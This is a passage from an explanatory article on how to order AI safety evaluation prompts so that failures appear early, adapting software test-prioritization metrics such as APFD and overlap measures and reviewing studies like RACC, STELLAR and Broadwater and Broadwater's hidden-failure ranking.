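
### When every failing test counts as its own failure

Many teams have no list of faults, only a record of which tests failed. *TERMINATOR* (2019), a study of automated user interface tests, kept the APFD formula but counted each failed test separately instead of counting faults, and renamed the score the "average percentage of failures detected". Evaluators of AI models often do much the same when they count failing prompts.

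This change lowers the highest score that an ordering can reach. One test can no longer find three failures at once, so k failures need k tests. The best ordering puts the failing tests in positions 1 to k, which add up to k(k + 1)/2. Putting that sum into the formula, with m equal to k, gives

best APFD = 1 − k/(2n)

The worst ordering puts the failing tests in the last k positions and scores k/(2n). If 200 of 1,000 tests fail, every possible ordering scores between 0.10 and 0.90. In the small example, six of the ten tests fail, so the limits are 0.30 and 0.70. Ordering A scores 0.70 by this count, which is lower than its earlier 0.825 but is the highest score possible.

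The limits also change when an evaluator takes more samples. Broadwater and Broadwater found that with more samples, the number of failing prompts for Qwen 2.5 7B doubled from 771 to 1,554 of 5,694, which lowers the highest possible APFD from 0.93 to 0.86. Gemma 3n E4B failed on only 290 prompts within 150 responses, so its highest possible score is 0.97. Raw scores for the two models are therefore on different scales.

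The remedy is to rescale the score so that the worst possible ordering gets 0 and the best gets 1:

rescaled APFD = [APFD − k/(2n)] / (1 − k/n)

An APFD of 0.80 on 150 responses per prompt would become 0.91 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma. The rescaled score also has a simple meaning. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failing test comes before a randomly chosen passing test, which statisticians call the area under the ROC curve. A random ordering averages 0.5, both before and after rescaling. (Some papers call this rescaled score "normalised APFD" too, although it is a different calculation from NAPFD.)

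Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, used this kind of rescaling for image classifiers. They altered pictures of digits and clothing to provoke mistakes and counted each misclassified picture as its own failure. Their method trains a simpler copy of the classifier, makes mutants of the copy, and prioritizes pictures whose classification changes in many of the mutants. They selected a subset of pictures, scored the order within it with APFD, and rescaled the score between its theoretical minimum and maximum.

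Rahman and Eisty concluded that their method ordered the pictures better than the alternatives did. But its APFD scores in all 24 combinations of dataset, attack, classifier and type of mutant were between 0.49 and 0.51, which is what a random ordering would get. The method may still have been good at choosing which pictures to include. They measured this with the fault detection rate, as Abbasishahkoo and colleagues did, and their method often scored higher than the alternatives. However, two of the rates they reported are above 1, which is impossible under their own definition, so these figures may not be reliable.

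Rahman and Eisty also counted kinds of mistakes, such as reading a 7 as a 1. With ten labels, there are 90 kinds. They divided the area under each method's curve by the area under the best possible curve, which is another way to put scores on a common scale. Several of these ratios are also above 1. Two methods that favour unusual pictures found fewer misclassified pictures than the other methods, including random selection, but did best at covering different kinds of mistakes.

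Rescaling does not solve the problem of stopping early. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tests fail, and an ordering puts 100 passing tests first, then all 200 failing ones, then the rest. Its APFD of 0.80 and rescaled score of 0.875 both look good, but an evaluator who ran only the first 10% of the tests would find no failures.

Even a perfect ordering could reveal only 100 of those 200 failures in the first 100 tests, a recall of 50%. For Qwen's 1,554 failing prompts, the highest possible recall after the first tenth of the tests is about 37%. An evaluator who plans to stop there should therefore calculate recall at that point on earlier models and compare it with the highest possible recall, whatever the ordering's APFD.

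## Ranking safety tests so that failures appear early

Evaluators can calculate APFD only after they know which tests fail. To order a new model's tests, they need a ranking rule that works before the failures are known. Software testers have devised several such rules, and each has a counterpart for prompts.

### Greedy rules

*Total greedy*, the simplest rule, runs the tests in order from the one that covers the most to the one that covers the least. Suppose the tester could see the detection matrix for the ten-test example and count the failures each test reveals. t1 and t2 reveal three each, so they go first. t3, t4, t5 and t6 tie for third place with one each. If the tie breaks badly, the order is t1, t2, t5, t6, t3, t4. t5 and t6 then add nothing, because t1 and t2 have already revealed f1 and f4. The positions at which the failures first appear add up to 20, and the APFD is 0.80.

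With *additional greedy*, the tester recounts the remaining tests after each choice and picks the one that covers the most items not yet covered. Once t1 and t2 have run, t3 and t4 would each cover one new item, and t5 and t6 would cover none. The order is t1, t2, t3, t4, and the APFD is 0.85, the highest possible.

Eventually, no remaining test adds anything new. *AGA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to continue. Under the original 1999 rule, the tester could order the leftover tests by any other method, such as total greedy. Under a 2002 revision, which most researchers now use, the tester clears the record and starts another round with the leftover tests. In the example, the second round puts t5 and t6 ahead of the four tests that find nothing.

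Li and colleagues limit the number of rounds to save computing time. They reason that code that many tests have already covered probably contains no more faults. This reasoning looks weaker for a language model, which may refuse ten requests about a weapon and comply with the eleventh.

Testers don't have the detection matrix in advance, so they use a substitute. The most common is code coverage, a record of which lines of the program each test executed on an earlier version.

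When tests are ordered by a stand-in for fault detection, such as code coverage, how early a fault is found can depend heavily on luck. *Test Case Prioritization Using Partial Attention* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a seven-line program with one faulty line, which only one of four tests reveals. The additional greedy algorithm starts with a test that covers five lines. Two of the remaining tests would then each add one new line. If the tester picks the one that reaches the faulty line, the APFD is 0.625. Otherwise it is 0.375. The paper breaks such ties in favour of the test that would have added more new lines in the previous round. That works here, but the coverage data contain no information about which of the two lines is faulty.

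Luo and colleagues compared several rules on 30 Java programs. These are the average scores for ordering individual tests:

| Rule | What the ranker looks at | Average APFD |
|---|---|---|
| Additional greedy | Lines executed | 0.898 |
| Search-based | Lines executed | 0.883 |
| Diversity of topics | Text of the tests | 0.828 |
| Diversity of wording | Text of the tests | 0.819 |
| Diversity of execution | Lines executed | 0.795 |
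| Total greedy | Lines executed | 0.794 |

Additional greedy beat total greedy by about 0.10. When Luo and colleagues ordered whole files of tests, the gap shrank to about 0.04. According to Li and colleagues, no known technique consistently outperforms additional greedy.

### Coverage for prompts

An evaluator can apply the greedy rules to prompts by labelling each one with the risks, attack techniques and languages it involves. Total greedy then runs the prompts with the most labels first, while additional greedy repeatedly picks the prompt that adds the most labels not yet covered. If each prompt has only one label, additional greedy runs one prompt for every label, then a second for every label, and so on. Labels are only a rough guide, because a model may respond very differently to two prompts with the same labels.

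Some researchers look inside the model instead. A neural network has no lines of code to count, so earlier work counted which of its artificial neurons a test activated. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that most of this activity in a language model has nothing to do with safety. Their method has three steps:

1. Give the model 100 harmful prompts and record its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, in four of its middle layers.
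2. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the 64 directions along which those activations vary most. The researchers treat these directions as safety concepts.
3. Score every test prompt on each direction, and measure how much of this space the test suite covers.

Coverage is measured in six ways, including the share of directions that at least one prompt activates strongly and the share of pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the directions represent safety, because harmful prompts also differ in topic, length and style.

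Wei and colleagues tested the method on three open models with about 7 billion parameters each (Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5) and two safety benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench. When they added harmless prompts to a suite, the average neuron coverage score rose by 22% on SorryBench and 43% on ORBench, while RACC's combined score rose by only 1% and 3%. Neuron coverage seems to rise with any novelty, even when it is useless for safety testing.

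They then used both kinds of coverage to rank prompts. Half of the prompts were padding, either rephrased duplicates or harmless instructions. They grouped the prompts into batches and ranked each batch by how much coverage it would add to a fixed starting set. On SorryBench, the first half of the ranking contained 75% of the valid prompts with the best version of RACC and 25% with neuron coverage. On ORBench, the figures were 67% and 38%.

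A random order would have selected about 50% by that point, so neuron coverage did worse than chance. RACC's lead over chance is only about half as large as its lead over neuron coverage. The experiment also measured only how well each method filtered out padding. Selecting a valid prompt doesn't mean finding a failure, because a well-trained model might refuse all the valid prompts.

A second experiment comes closer to measuring failures. The pool contained attack prompts for SorryBench, 70% of which had failed to get a harmful answer. Halfway through, the three combined versions of RACC had selected an average of 110 to 115 successful attacks, compared with 89 for neuron coverage. They had also reached 37 or 38 categories of harm, compared with 33. On a score much like APFD, where a random order would average about 0.50, the RACC versions averaged 0.66 to 0.70 and neuron coverage averaged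 0.56. The advantage varied by model, and on Llama 2 one version of RACC had found 74 successful attacks at the halfway point, while neuron coverage had found 72.

This method requires access to a model's internal activations, which rules out most outside testing of commercial models. The ranking also depends on the 100 starting prompts. The combined coverage score was 25% lower when the test prompts shared no harm categories with the starting prompts than when they shared all their categories. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that their scores track specific concepts, but it also means the method may rank unfamiliar kinds of harm near the bottom.

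### Spreading tests out

Diversity-based ranking assumes that failures cluster. If a test passes, similar tests will probably pass too, so the next test should be as different as possible from those already chosen. In *adaptive random* ranking, the tester draws a few random candidates from the remaining tests and measures how far each one is from the closest test already chosen. The candidate with the greatest distance runs next.

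Testers can measure the distance between two tests by comparing the lines of code they execute or the text of the tests. Luo and colleagues found that the text-based versions scored slightly higher, but these depend on how programmers write their tests. Text-based ranking did poorly on one program whose tests used uninformative names such as "param1" and "v2" throughout. Prompts could cause a similar problem. If many attack prompts share a long template and differ only in one harmful request, a text comparison may mostly reflect the template.

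Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, applied this approach to 46 sets of prompts for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They changed the usual method by measuring distance only from tests that had passed, so tests similar to a known failure stay near the top of the list. They reasoned that developers benefit from seeing several similar failures, because a pattern is easier to spot and fix.

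The paper's most successful distance measure compresses two texts together and checks how much space this saves, since similar texts compress well together. It raised APFD by an average of 7.24 points out of 100 compared with a random order. (The paper gives this as a percentage, but its largest gain, 34.3%, is the difference between scores of 82.6 and 48.3.) On one logic task, it scored 35.6, while a random order scored 49.9. The tasks tested accuracy in areas such as arithmetic and reasoning, so the results may not carry over to safety prompts.

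Searching near known failures tends to find more failing prompts, but they may all come from the same behaviour. An evaluator who wants a list of distinct behaviours might do better with the original version, which picks tests far from every test already run.

### Searching for a good order

Search-based ranking tries to improve the ordering as a whole. A typical version uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with a set of orderings, scores each by how early it covers the program's code, combines parts of the best ones, makes random changes and repeats. In the study by Luo and colleagues, its average APFD was slightly below that of additional greedy, a much simpler method. A longer search would not necessarily help, because the algorithm optimizes early code coverage rather than fault detection.

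An evaluator could search for an order of prompts in the same way, using coverage of risk categories as the score. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) instead applies evolutionary search to the prompts themselves. In its safety tests, each prompt has eight features covering content, style and alterations such as misspellings, which gives 5,600 combinations. The search starts with 20 random combinations. One language model writes the prompts, the model under test answers them and a judge model scores the answers. Combinations that provoke worse answers are more likely to survive and contribute features to the next set.

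Across safety tests and tests of in-car navigation assistants, this method found on average 2.5 times as many failures as existing methods, and up to 4.3 times as many. But it generates new tests for each model, so there is no fixed suite to order and no total number of failures from which to calculate recall.

### Using past failures

History-based ranking runs the tests that have failed most often, or most recently, first. *Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Test Case Prioritization and Selection in Continuous Integration* gives the underlying hypothesis, that tests which failed before are more likely to fail again. The tester doesn't need access to the program's code, but new tests have no history to rank them by. *Comparative Study of Machine Learning Test Case Prioritization for Continuous Integration Testing* (2022) warns that a tester who uses only very recent results may miss relevant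 failures.

The evaluator can rank prompts by how often they made earlier models fail. This takes little work if the old results are still available. But developers may have trained the new model to refuse those prompts, in which case the ranking will put failures they have already fixed at the top.

Learned ranking combines past results with other information. The tester trains a statistical model on earlier tests and their outcomes, then sorts new tests by how likely the model predicts they are to fail. The 2022 comparison covered support-vector machines, neural networks, boosted decision trees and LambdaRank, which learns to put items in the right order. The best choice can depend on how much history is available and how much time there is for testing. The 2018 reinforcement learning paper describes a ranker that needs no prior training and learns from the results of each round of tests.

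### Predicting hidden failures

Broadwater and Broadwater tested a learned ranking on safety prompts, using their short and long AIRBench runs (five and 150 responses per prompt). After the short run, 4,923 of the 5,694 prompts had produced no failures from Qwen and 5,610 had produced none from Gemma. During the long run, 790 of those prompts failed at least once for Qwen (16.0%) and 214 for Gemma (3.8%). Broadwater and Broadwater call these hidden failures, and they wanted to know whether the short run's results could predict them.

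They described each prompt with 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning and 35 measures of its wording, such as length, readability and punctuation. They then trained boosted decision trees on the results of the short run. To prevent the trees from just recognizing near-copies, they divided the prompts into five parts and kept all prompts with the same intent in the same part. A model trained on four parts scored the prompts in the fifth. They ranked the apparently safe prompts by score and checked the top 10% against the long run.

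The top 10% of prompts contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with an expected 10% for a random selection. Of the selected prompts, 41% had hidden failures for Qwen and 7% for Gemma.

They also tried simpler rankings:

| How they ranked the prompts | Qwen: hidden failures found | Gemma: hidden failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, meaning and wording | 201 (25.4%) | 40 (18.7%) |
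| Decision trees, all features | 198 (25.1%) | 44 (20.6%) |
| Similarity to the five closest failing prompts | 190 (24.1%) | 36 (16.8%) |
| Share of the 20 closest prompts that failed | 183 (23.2%) | 39 (18.2%) |
| Logistic regression, meaning and wording | 129 (16.3%) | 33 (15.4%) |
| Longest prompts first | 65 (8.2%) | 35 (16.4%) |
| Shortest prompts first | 45 (5.7%) | 6 (2.8%) |
| Random selection (expected) | 79 (10%) | 21 (10%) |

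Ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures worked almost as well as the decision trees, and an evaluator can do it without training a model. The most useful information differed between the two models. Measures of wording alone found 196 hidden failures for Qwen but only 24 for Gemma, barely more than chance. Running the longest prompts first helped with Gemma but was slightly worse than chance with Qwen. Many of the differences for Gemma are only a few prompts, and Broadwater and Broadwater did not test whether the methods differed by a statistically significant amount.

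#### The most that a top tenth could find

An early cut point limits recall here too. Qwen's top 10% contained 493 prompts, so a perfect ranking could have found at most 493 of the 790 hidden failures, or 62%. The actual ranking found 41% of that maximum. Gemma's top 10% contained 561 prompts, enough to include all 214 hidden failures, but the ranking found only 40 of them.

If a share f of the prompts fail and the evaluator runs a share b, recall cannot exceed b/f (or 100%, if b is larger than f). To find 90% of Qwen's hidden failures, even an evaluator with perfect foresight would have to run 711 prompts, or 14.4% of those that looked safe. The limit is much looser if the evaluator counts failing behaviours rather than failing prompts. If those 790 failing prompts came from 50 behaviours, 493 well-chosen prompts could reveal all 50.

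#### What the ranking adds

The short run had already found many failures, so the evaluator's total recall is higher than 25.4%. For Qwen, the short run and the top 10% together found 972 of the 1,561 prompts that failed in either run, or 62%, compared with an expected 54% or so for a random 10%. For Gemma, the ranking raised total recall from about 35% to 42%. These gains are useful, but the evaluator would find most of the failures by running every prompt five times.

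All the methods in the table choose which prompts get 150 more responses. An evaluator could instead use the same total to give every apparently safe prompt 15 more. By the repeated-sampling formula, a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 14% chance of failing at least once in 15 responses and a 78% chance in 150. Giving every such prompt 15 responses would therefore find about 18% as many failing prompts as giving every one 150. For prompts that fail 3% of the time, it would find about 37% as many. Spreading responses evenly would therefore usually beat choosing prompts at random, and it might match the learned ranking unless most hidden failures are very rare.

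The judge model, GPT-4o-mini, is another source of uncertainty. One author graded 200 responses without seeing its verdicts and agreed with it on 80.0% of them. The judge caught 76% of the responses that the author considered failures, and the author agreed with 81% of the failures that the judge flagged. If the judge consistently misgrades answers to certain kinds of prompts, the decision trees could learn to predict its mistakes. The long run would then appear to confirm those predictions, because the same judge graded both runs.

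Broadwater and Broadwater repeated the exercise with Qwen on 313 prompts from StrongREJECT, taking five responses and then 20 more. Without a safety instruction, the top 10% contained 3 of 21 hidden failures, when chance would give about two. With a safety instruction, the top 10% contained one of only two hidden failures. Counts this small are weak evidence about whether the method works on other benchmarks.

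The authors do not present the method as a way to certify a model as safe, since most hidden failures were outside the top 10%. They also trained a separate ranking for each model on that model's own responses. An evaluator would therefore need to show that the Qwen ranking transfers to a new model before using it there and skipping the short run.

### Cheap tests before expert tests

AI companies also have to decide how to sequence whole groups of tests, and cost plays a large part. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, calls for "scalable" evaluations that can keep up with frequent releases, and periodic deeper investigations to validate them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the scalable evaluations as a growing set of automated tests and the deeper investigations as led by experts. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote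 its Preparedness Framework* describes the expert investigations as more rigorous but less frequent. Some releases may therefore have new results only from the automated tests.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, show a similar progression from question sets to work with people. The biology section of an earlier card begins with questions and tasks on subjects such as virology and bioinformatics. It then covers an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a task, followed by red teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour) by experts and with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The card presents the tests in this order, but Anthropic may have run them in a different order or at the same time.

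Automated tests can sometimes settle a question without expert work. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research, because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. The argument is reasonable if Mythos 5 is below the threshold and the evaluations measure the abilities needed to automate AI research.

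Automated tests can stop being informative for stronger models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for those two models, notes that models keep reaching the top of the formal tests. Anthropic's higher threshold on chemical and biological weapons concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic considers the formal tests insufficient for this threshold, so it adds red teaming and uplift trials. Even then, it judged only "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold.

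Running cheap tests first often makes sense even when the expensive ones find more failures. In the ten-test example with costly agent tasks, the ordering that started with two cheap tests, t3 and t4, had the highest cost-adjusted score. But an evaluator who ran all eight cheap tests and then stopped would miss half of the failures. Putting cheap tests first is fairly safe if the expensive tests will run anyway, but much riskier if evaluators might skip them after a good result on the cheap ones.

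OpenAI and Anthropic cite the pace of releases and the limits of formal tests as reasons for combining the two kinds of tests. Outsiders can't tell from these reasons how many problems the automated tests miss. A company could measure this by running both the automated and the expert tests on several models, whatever the automated results, and counting the problems that only the experts found. OpenAI plans to validate its automated tests with deeper investigations, which could provide these counts if the company published them.

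## Measuring whether two orderings find the same failures

Two orderings with the same APFD can find different failures first, as A and B do in the ten-test example. Luo and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two techniques score 0.60 and 0.20. The second technique is much worse on average, but its first ten tests might find only faults that the first ten tests of the better technique miss, so a tester who knew that might want to run both.

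To measure this, a tester compares what two orderings have found by the same cut point. If A and B are the two sets of failures, the *overlap* (failures that both found, divided by failures that at least one found) is

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Statisticians call this the Jaccard index. It is 0 when the sets have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. Luo and colleagues took the measure from an earlier study by Henard and colleagues. They label some tables "Jaccard distance", which normally means one minus the index, but higher values in those tables mean more agreement.

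### Overlap in the ten-test example

After two tests, ordering A (t1, t3) has found f1, f2, f3 and f7. Ordering B (t2, t4) has found f4, f5, f6 and f8, and ordering C (t1, t4) has found f1, f2, f3 and f8. A and B have no failures in common. A and C share three of the five failures they found between them, so their overlap is 0.6.

| Tests run | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
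| 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every pair reaches an overlap of 1 by the fourth test, because by then each ordering has found every failure. Any two orderings of the same suite will reach 1 if they run for long enough, so an overlap figure means little without its cut point.

After two tests, A and C agree fairly well, but each has found only half of the eight failures, and both have missed f4, f5 and f6. A and B disagree completely and have missed nothing between them. This follows from simple counting. Adding the failures that each ordering found counts the shared ones twice, so

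combined recall = (recall of first + recall of second) / (1 + overlap)

For A and C, this is (0.5 + 0.5) / 1.6 = 62.5%, or five of the eight failures. For A and B, it is 100%. If both recalls are fixed, more overlap means the orderings find fewer failures in total. High overlap is good only if it reflects high recall in both orderings.

Overlap also counts every failure equally, but an evaluator could weight failures by severity. If f8 has a severity of 10 and every other failure has a severity of 1, the failures that A and C share have a total severity of 3, and the failures found by either total 14. Their overlap falls from 0.60 to 0.21 because only C found f8.

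### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose two orderings both have recall r, and whether one finds a failure has no bearing on whether the other does. The chance that both find a given failure is r². The chance that at least one does is 2r − r². With many failures, the expected overlap is therefore about

r² / (2r − r²) = r / (2 − r)

Two orderings that each find 75% of the failures would have a 60% overlap by chance alone. Above 50% recall, some overlap is unavoidable. If each ordering misses a quarter of the failures, their misses cover at most half of the total, so at least half are found by both.

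| Recall of each ordering | Overlap expected by chance | Lowest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14% | 0% |
| 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 75% | 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 67% | 60% |
| 90% | 82% | 80% |

Unequal recalls also limit how high the overlap can be. If one ordering finds 20% of the failures and the other finds 80%, their overlap cannot exceed 25%, even if the second finds every failure the first does.

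The formula assumes that all failures are equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose a suite can reveal 100 failures. Half are easy, and any ordering has a 90% chance of finding each one by the cut point. The other half are hard, with a 10% chance each. Average recall is 50%, so the formula predicts an overlap of 33%. But two independent orderings would both find about 41 failures, and at least one would find about 59, for an overlap of 69%. They agree because both find the easy failures, and each still misses about 45 of the 50 hard ones. (The same mixture causes trouble for capture-recapture, a method that uses overlap to estimate how many failures remain undiscovered.)

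An evaluator with complete results for an earlier model can simulate a better baseline. They would shuffle the suite many times, follow each random ordering until it has found as many failures as the real orderings did, and average the overlap between pairs of random orderings. If the real orderings overlap by more than this average, they probably favour the same failures for some reason besides ease of detection.

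The baseline also depends on what counts as one failure. If each failing prompt counts separately, two orderings can share a failure only by selecting the same prompt. Broadwater and Broadwater's learned ranking found 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures in its top tenth. Two independent rankings with that recall would overlap by about 15%, but the overlap could be far higher if the evaluator counted behaviours instead of prompts.

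### Orderings with and without access to the code

Henard and colleagues published the best-known evidence of high overlap in 2016. They compared *white-box* techniques, which use a program's code, with *black-box* techniques, which do not. The best black-box techniques were combinatorial interaction testing, which orders tests to cover many combinations of input settings early, and two techniques that make the tested inputs as varied as possible.

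The fault detection rates of black-box and white-box techniques differed by at most 4%. After testers ran the first 10% of each ordering, at least 60% of the faults found were already common to both. Henard and colleagues saw this as good news for testers without access to the source code, who seem to lose little by ranking tests without it.

A later study found that white-box and black-box techniques were also close in effectiveness on programs built in Simulink, a graphical tool for designing control systems. In *An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques*, the best white-box technique did significantly better on four Simulink models and the best black-box technique on one. Where white-box techniques did better, the median APFD of the black-box ones was still quite close. But orderings with close APFD scores can overlap by any amount, as orderings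 A and B show, so this result supports only the first half of what Henard and colleagues found.

Outside evaluators of AI systems usually have only black-box access too. If the software result held for AI systems, these evaluators would lose little by ranking prompts by their text. However, these studies tested conventional programs, and a language model's internal activations are a very different kind of information from a list of executed lines.

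The 60% figure is also weaker evidence of thorough testing than it looks, because it could occur whether each ordering found most of the faults or only a few. If each had found 75% of the faults, chance would produce a 60% overlap. If each had found 80%, the overlap would be at least 60%, however similar or different the techniques were. If each had found only 30%, a 60% overlap would mean that the techniques strongly favoured the same faults, and about 62% of all the faults would still be undiscovered by either.

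An average APFD would not be enough either, because an ordering can score well and still find no failures in the first tenth of the tests.

### Static and dynamic orderings of Java programs

Luo and colleagues found much less agreement when they compared *static* techniques, which only read the code of the program or its tests, with *dynamic* techniques, which use a record of the lines each test executed. Their first study covered 30 Java programs, and the extended version in 2018 covered 58.

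For each program, they took 500 random mutants that the test suite could detect, or all of them if there were fewer. To calculate APFD, they put the mutants into groups of five, each representing one faulty version of the program. To calculate overlap, they recorded which of the sampled mutants each ordering had detected by a given cut point. They did this twice, once ordering whole test files and once ordering individual tests.

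#### Which techniques found faults earliest

These are the average APFD scores for the 58 programs:

| Technique | Kind | Whole files | Individual tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional greedy on functions called | Static | 0.790 | 0.818 |
| Total greedy on functions called | Static | 0.778 | 0.764 |
| Diversity of wording | Static | 0.777 | 0.813 |
| Diversity of topics | Static | 0.745 | 0.817 |
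| Additional greedy on lines executed | Dynamic | 0.769 | 0.898 |
| Search-based | Dynamic | 0.765 | 0.885 |
| Total greedy on lines executed | Dynamic | 0.738 | 0.809 |
| Adaptive random | Dynamic | 0.633 | 0.798 |

The two static greedy techniques use a call graph, a map of the functions each test could call, which a tool can build without running any code. When Luo and colleagues ordered whole files, the additional version scored highest, though only adaptive random was significantly worse than the other techniques in the table. When they ordered individual tests, additional greedy on lines executed and the search-based technique were clearly ahead, as in the smaller study.

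They suggest execution records are less useful for whole files because many files execute the same lines and the dynamic techniques ignore how many times a line has been covered. All the techniques did better on larger programs, perhaps because these tend to have more tests to reorder.

The effectiveness scores barely changed when the researchers varied the number of mutants in each faulty version from one to ten. The techniques also ranked in a similar order for most types of mutants, with the weakest agreement for some rare types. The effectiveness results therefore look fairly robust, at least for mutants.

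#### How far they found the same faults

Luo and colleagues report that, in the first 10% of the tests, static and dynamic techniques agreed on only about 25% of detected faults when ordering whole files and about 30% when ordering individual tests. The 2018 paper repeats these figures, but its summary of the results gives about 35% for individual tests.

Two techniques can have almost the same APFD and find different faults. In the 30-program study, additional greedy scored 0.793 for whole files when it used the call graph and 0.789 when it used lines executed. Yet the overlap between the two orderings was below 0.5 on 15 of the 30 programs, and below 0.25 on seven of those. On another eight programs, it was at least 0.75. In the larger study, it was below 0.5 on 30 of the 58 programs.

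Part of this variation probably comes from the small number of test files. Of the 30 programs, 17 had 20 or fewer, so the first 10% was at most two files. If two techniques put different files first, their overlap could drop sharply even if the rest of their orderings were nearly identical. In a safety suite with 2,000 prompts, the first 10% is 200 prompts, so a single different choice would matter much less.

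The reported averages also seem too low for the detailed results in the same papers. For individual tests, Luo and colleagues compared five static orderings with four dynamic ones on 58 programs, which makes 1,160 comparisons. (There were five static orderings because they built the topic-based technique with two different software packages.) They sorted the comparisons into four bands of overlap:

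| Overlap in the first 10% of individual tests | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 148 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 366 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 459 |
| 0.75 or more | 187 |

Even if every comparison had the lowest overlap in its band, the average would be about 40%, higher than both 30% and 35%. For whole files, the same calculation gives at least 28%, slightly above the reported 25%. Luo and colleagues may have combined the techniques in some other way to get their headline figures, but a typical pair of static and dynamic orderings still overlapped by more than "about 30%". In 56% of the comparisons for individual tests, the overlap was at least 50%.

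Agreement rose quickly as more tests ran. These are the shares of the 1,160 comparisons with an overlap of at least 0.5:

| What the techniques ordered | First 10% | First 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 33% | 91% |
| Individual tests | 56% | 99% |

Luo and colleagues point out that this is unsurprising, since both orderings have found more of the detectable faults by then. An evaluator who runs half of a suite would therefore learn little from agreement between two orderings. Agreement at early cut points is more informative, but also more sensitive to chance.

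#### Different faults of the same types

Luo and colleagues considered two reasons why the first tests in different orderings might detect different mutants. The techniques might favour different types of mutants, such as altered arithmetic or removed function calls. Or they might find the same types in different parts of the program.

To check, they counted the types that each technique detected in the first 10% of tests. The proportions were similar for all the techniques, so they concluded that location was the more likely explanation.

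Two orderings of a safety suite might each find ten failures involving weapons, ten involving fraud and ten involving privacy, without having a single failure in common. A report that listed only the number of failures in each category would make the two runs look identical. To measure overlap, the evaluator has to save a list of the individual failures.

### Why the two studies disagree

Henard and colleagues found an overlap of at least 60% in the first tenth of the tests, while Luo and colleagues reported averages of 25–30%. The studies differ most obviously in the techniques they tested. Luo and colleagues note that Henard and colleagues did not include the static techniques. The terms also don't correspond exactly, since the call-graph techniques are both static and white-box because they read the program's code without running it.

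The usual explanation for low overlap is that the techniques use different information. Luo and colleagues suggest this, since the static techniques rely on text or call graphs and the dynamic ones on lines executed. One result strongly supports this explanation. Additional greedy and the search-based technique both try to cover the same executed lines as early as possible, and their overlap for whole files was at least 0.75 on 56 of the 58 programs.

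Other pairs do not fit this explanation so well. The table below shows on how many of the 58 programs each pair had an overlap of at least 0.5 in the first 10%:

| Pair of orderings | Information used | Whole files | Individual tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional greedy and search-based | Same | 58 | 54 |
| Diversity of wording and diversity of topics | Same | 34 | 55 |
| Topic ranking with two software packages | Same | 29 | 30 |
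| Additional greedy and adaptive random | Same | 17 | 29 |
| Additional greedy on lines executed and on functions called | Different | 28 | 42 |
| Additional greedy and diversity of topics | Different | 17 | 47 |

Additional greedy and adaptive random use the same record of executed lines. Yet for individual tests, additional greedy agreed less often with adaptive random than with a technique that only read the text of the tests. How a technique uses its information seems to matter about as much as the information itself.

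Luo and colleagues built the same topic-ranking technique with two software packages, and the results had an overlap below 0.5 on about half of the programs. Someone who compared these orderings without knowing their origin might have concluded that they came from techniques that looked for different things.

An evaluator should therefore compare an ordering with another version of itself before comparing it with a different ordering. They could change the random seed, break ties differently or use another model to represent the meaning of the prompts. If two versions of the same ordering overlap by only 0.5, an overlap of 0.45 with a different ordering is weak evidence of a difference between the techniques.

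The two studies also used different programs. Luo and colleagues say they used more and larger programs than earlier studies, including that of Henard and colleagues. Overlap varied greatly between programs even for the same pair of techniques, so a different set of programs could easily give a different average. For the same reason, an evaluator should hesitate to assume that an overlap measured on one AI model will hold for another.

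Both studies used mutants, and the choice of mutants can affect overlap. Some mutants are so easy to detect that almost any test reveals them, and two orderings will nearly always agree on those. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not specifically control for such mutants. Including them would tend to raise the measured overlap, so they cannot explain why Luo and colleagues found less overlap than the other study. Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018) also say in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* that it is unclear how well results on mutants represent results on real faults.

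Finally, the two headline figures summarize different things. "At least 60%" is a minimum, while 25–30% is an average, and possibly not one over pairs of techniques. The results still conflict, since many of the pairs Luo and colleagues tested had an overlap well below 60%, but the real gap is probably smaller than the one between the two figures. Neither figure is a good default for a safety suite, so an evaluator who wants to know how much two rankings of prompts agree will have to measure it.

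### Combining dissimilar orderings

If two good orderings find different failures, running some tests from each may find more than running either alone. Luo and colleagues suggest combining static and dynamic information for this reason, but they leave it to future work and don't measure whether the combination finds more failures.

A simple way to combine two orderings is to take tests from each in turn and skip any that have already run. In the ten-test example, an evaluator with time for two tests would run the first test in A (t1) and the first in B (t2). This finds six of the eight failures, while either ordering alone finds four. Combining A with C still finds only four, because both start with t1 and the second test has to be t4.

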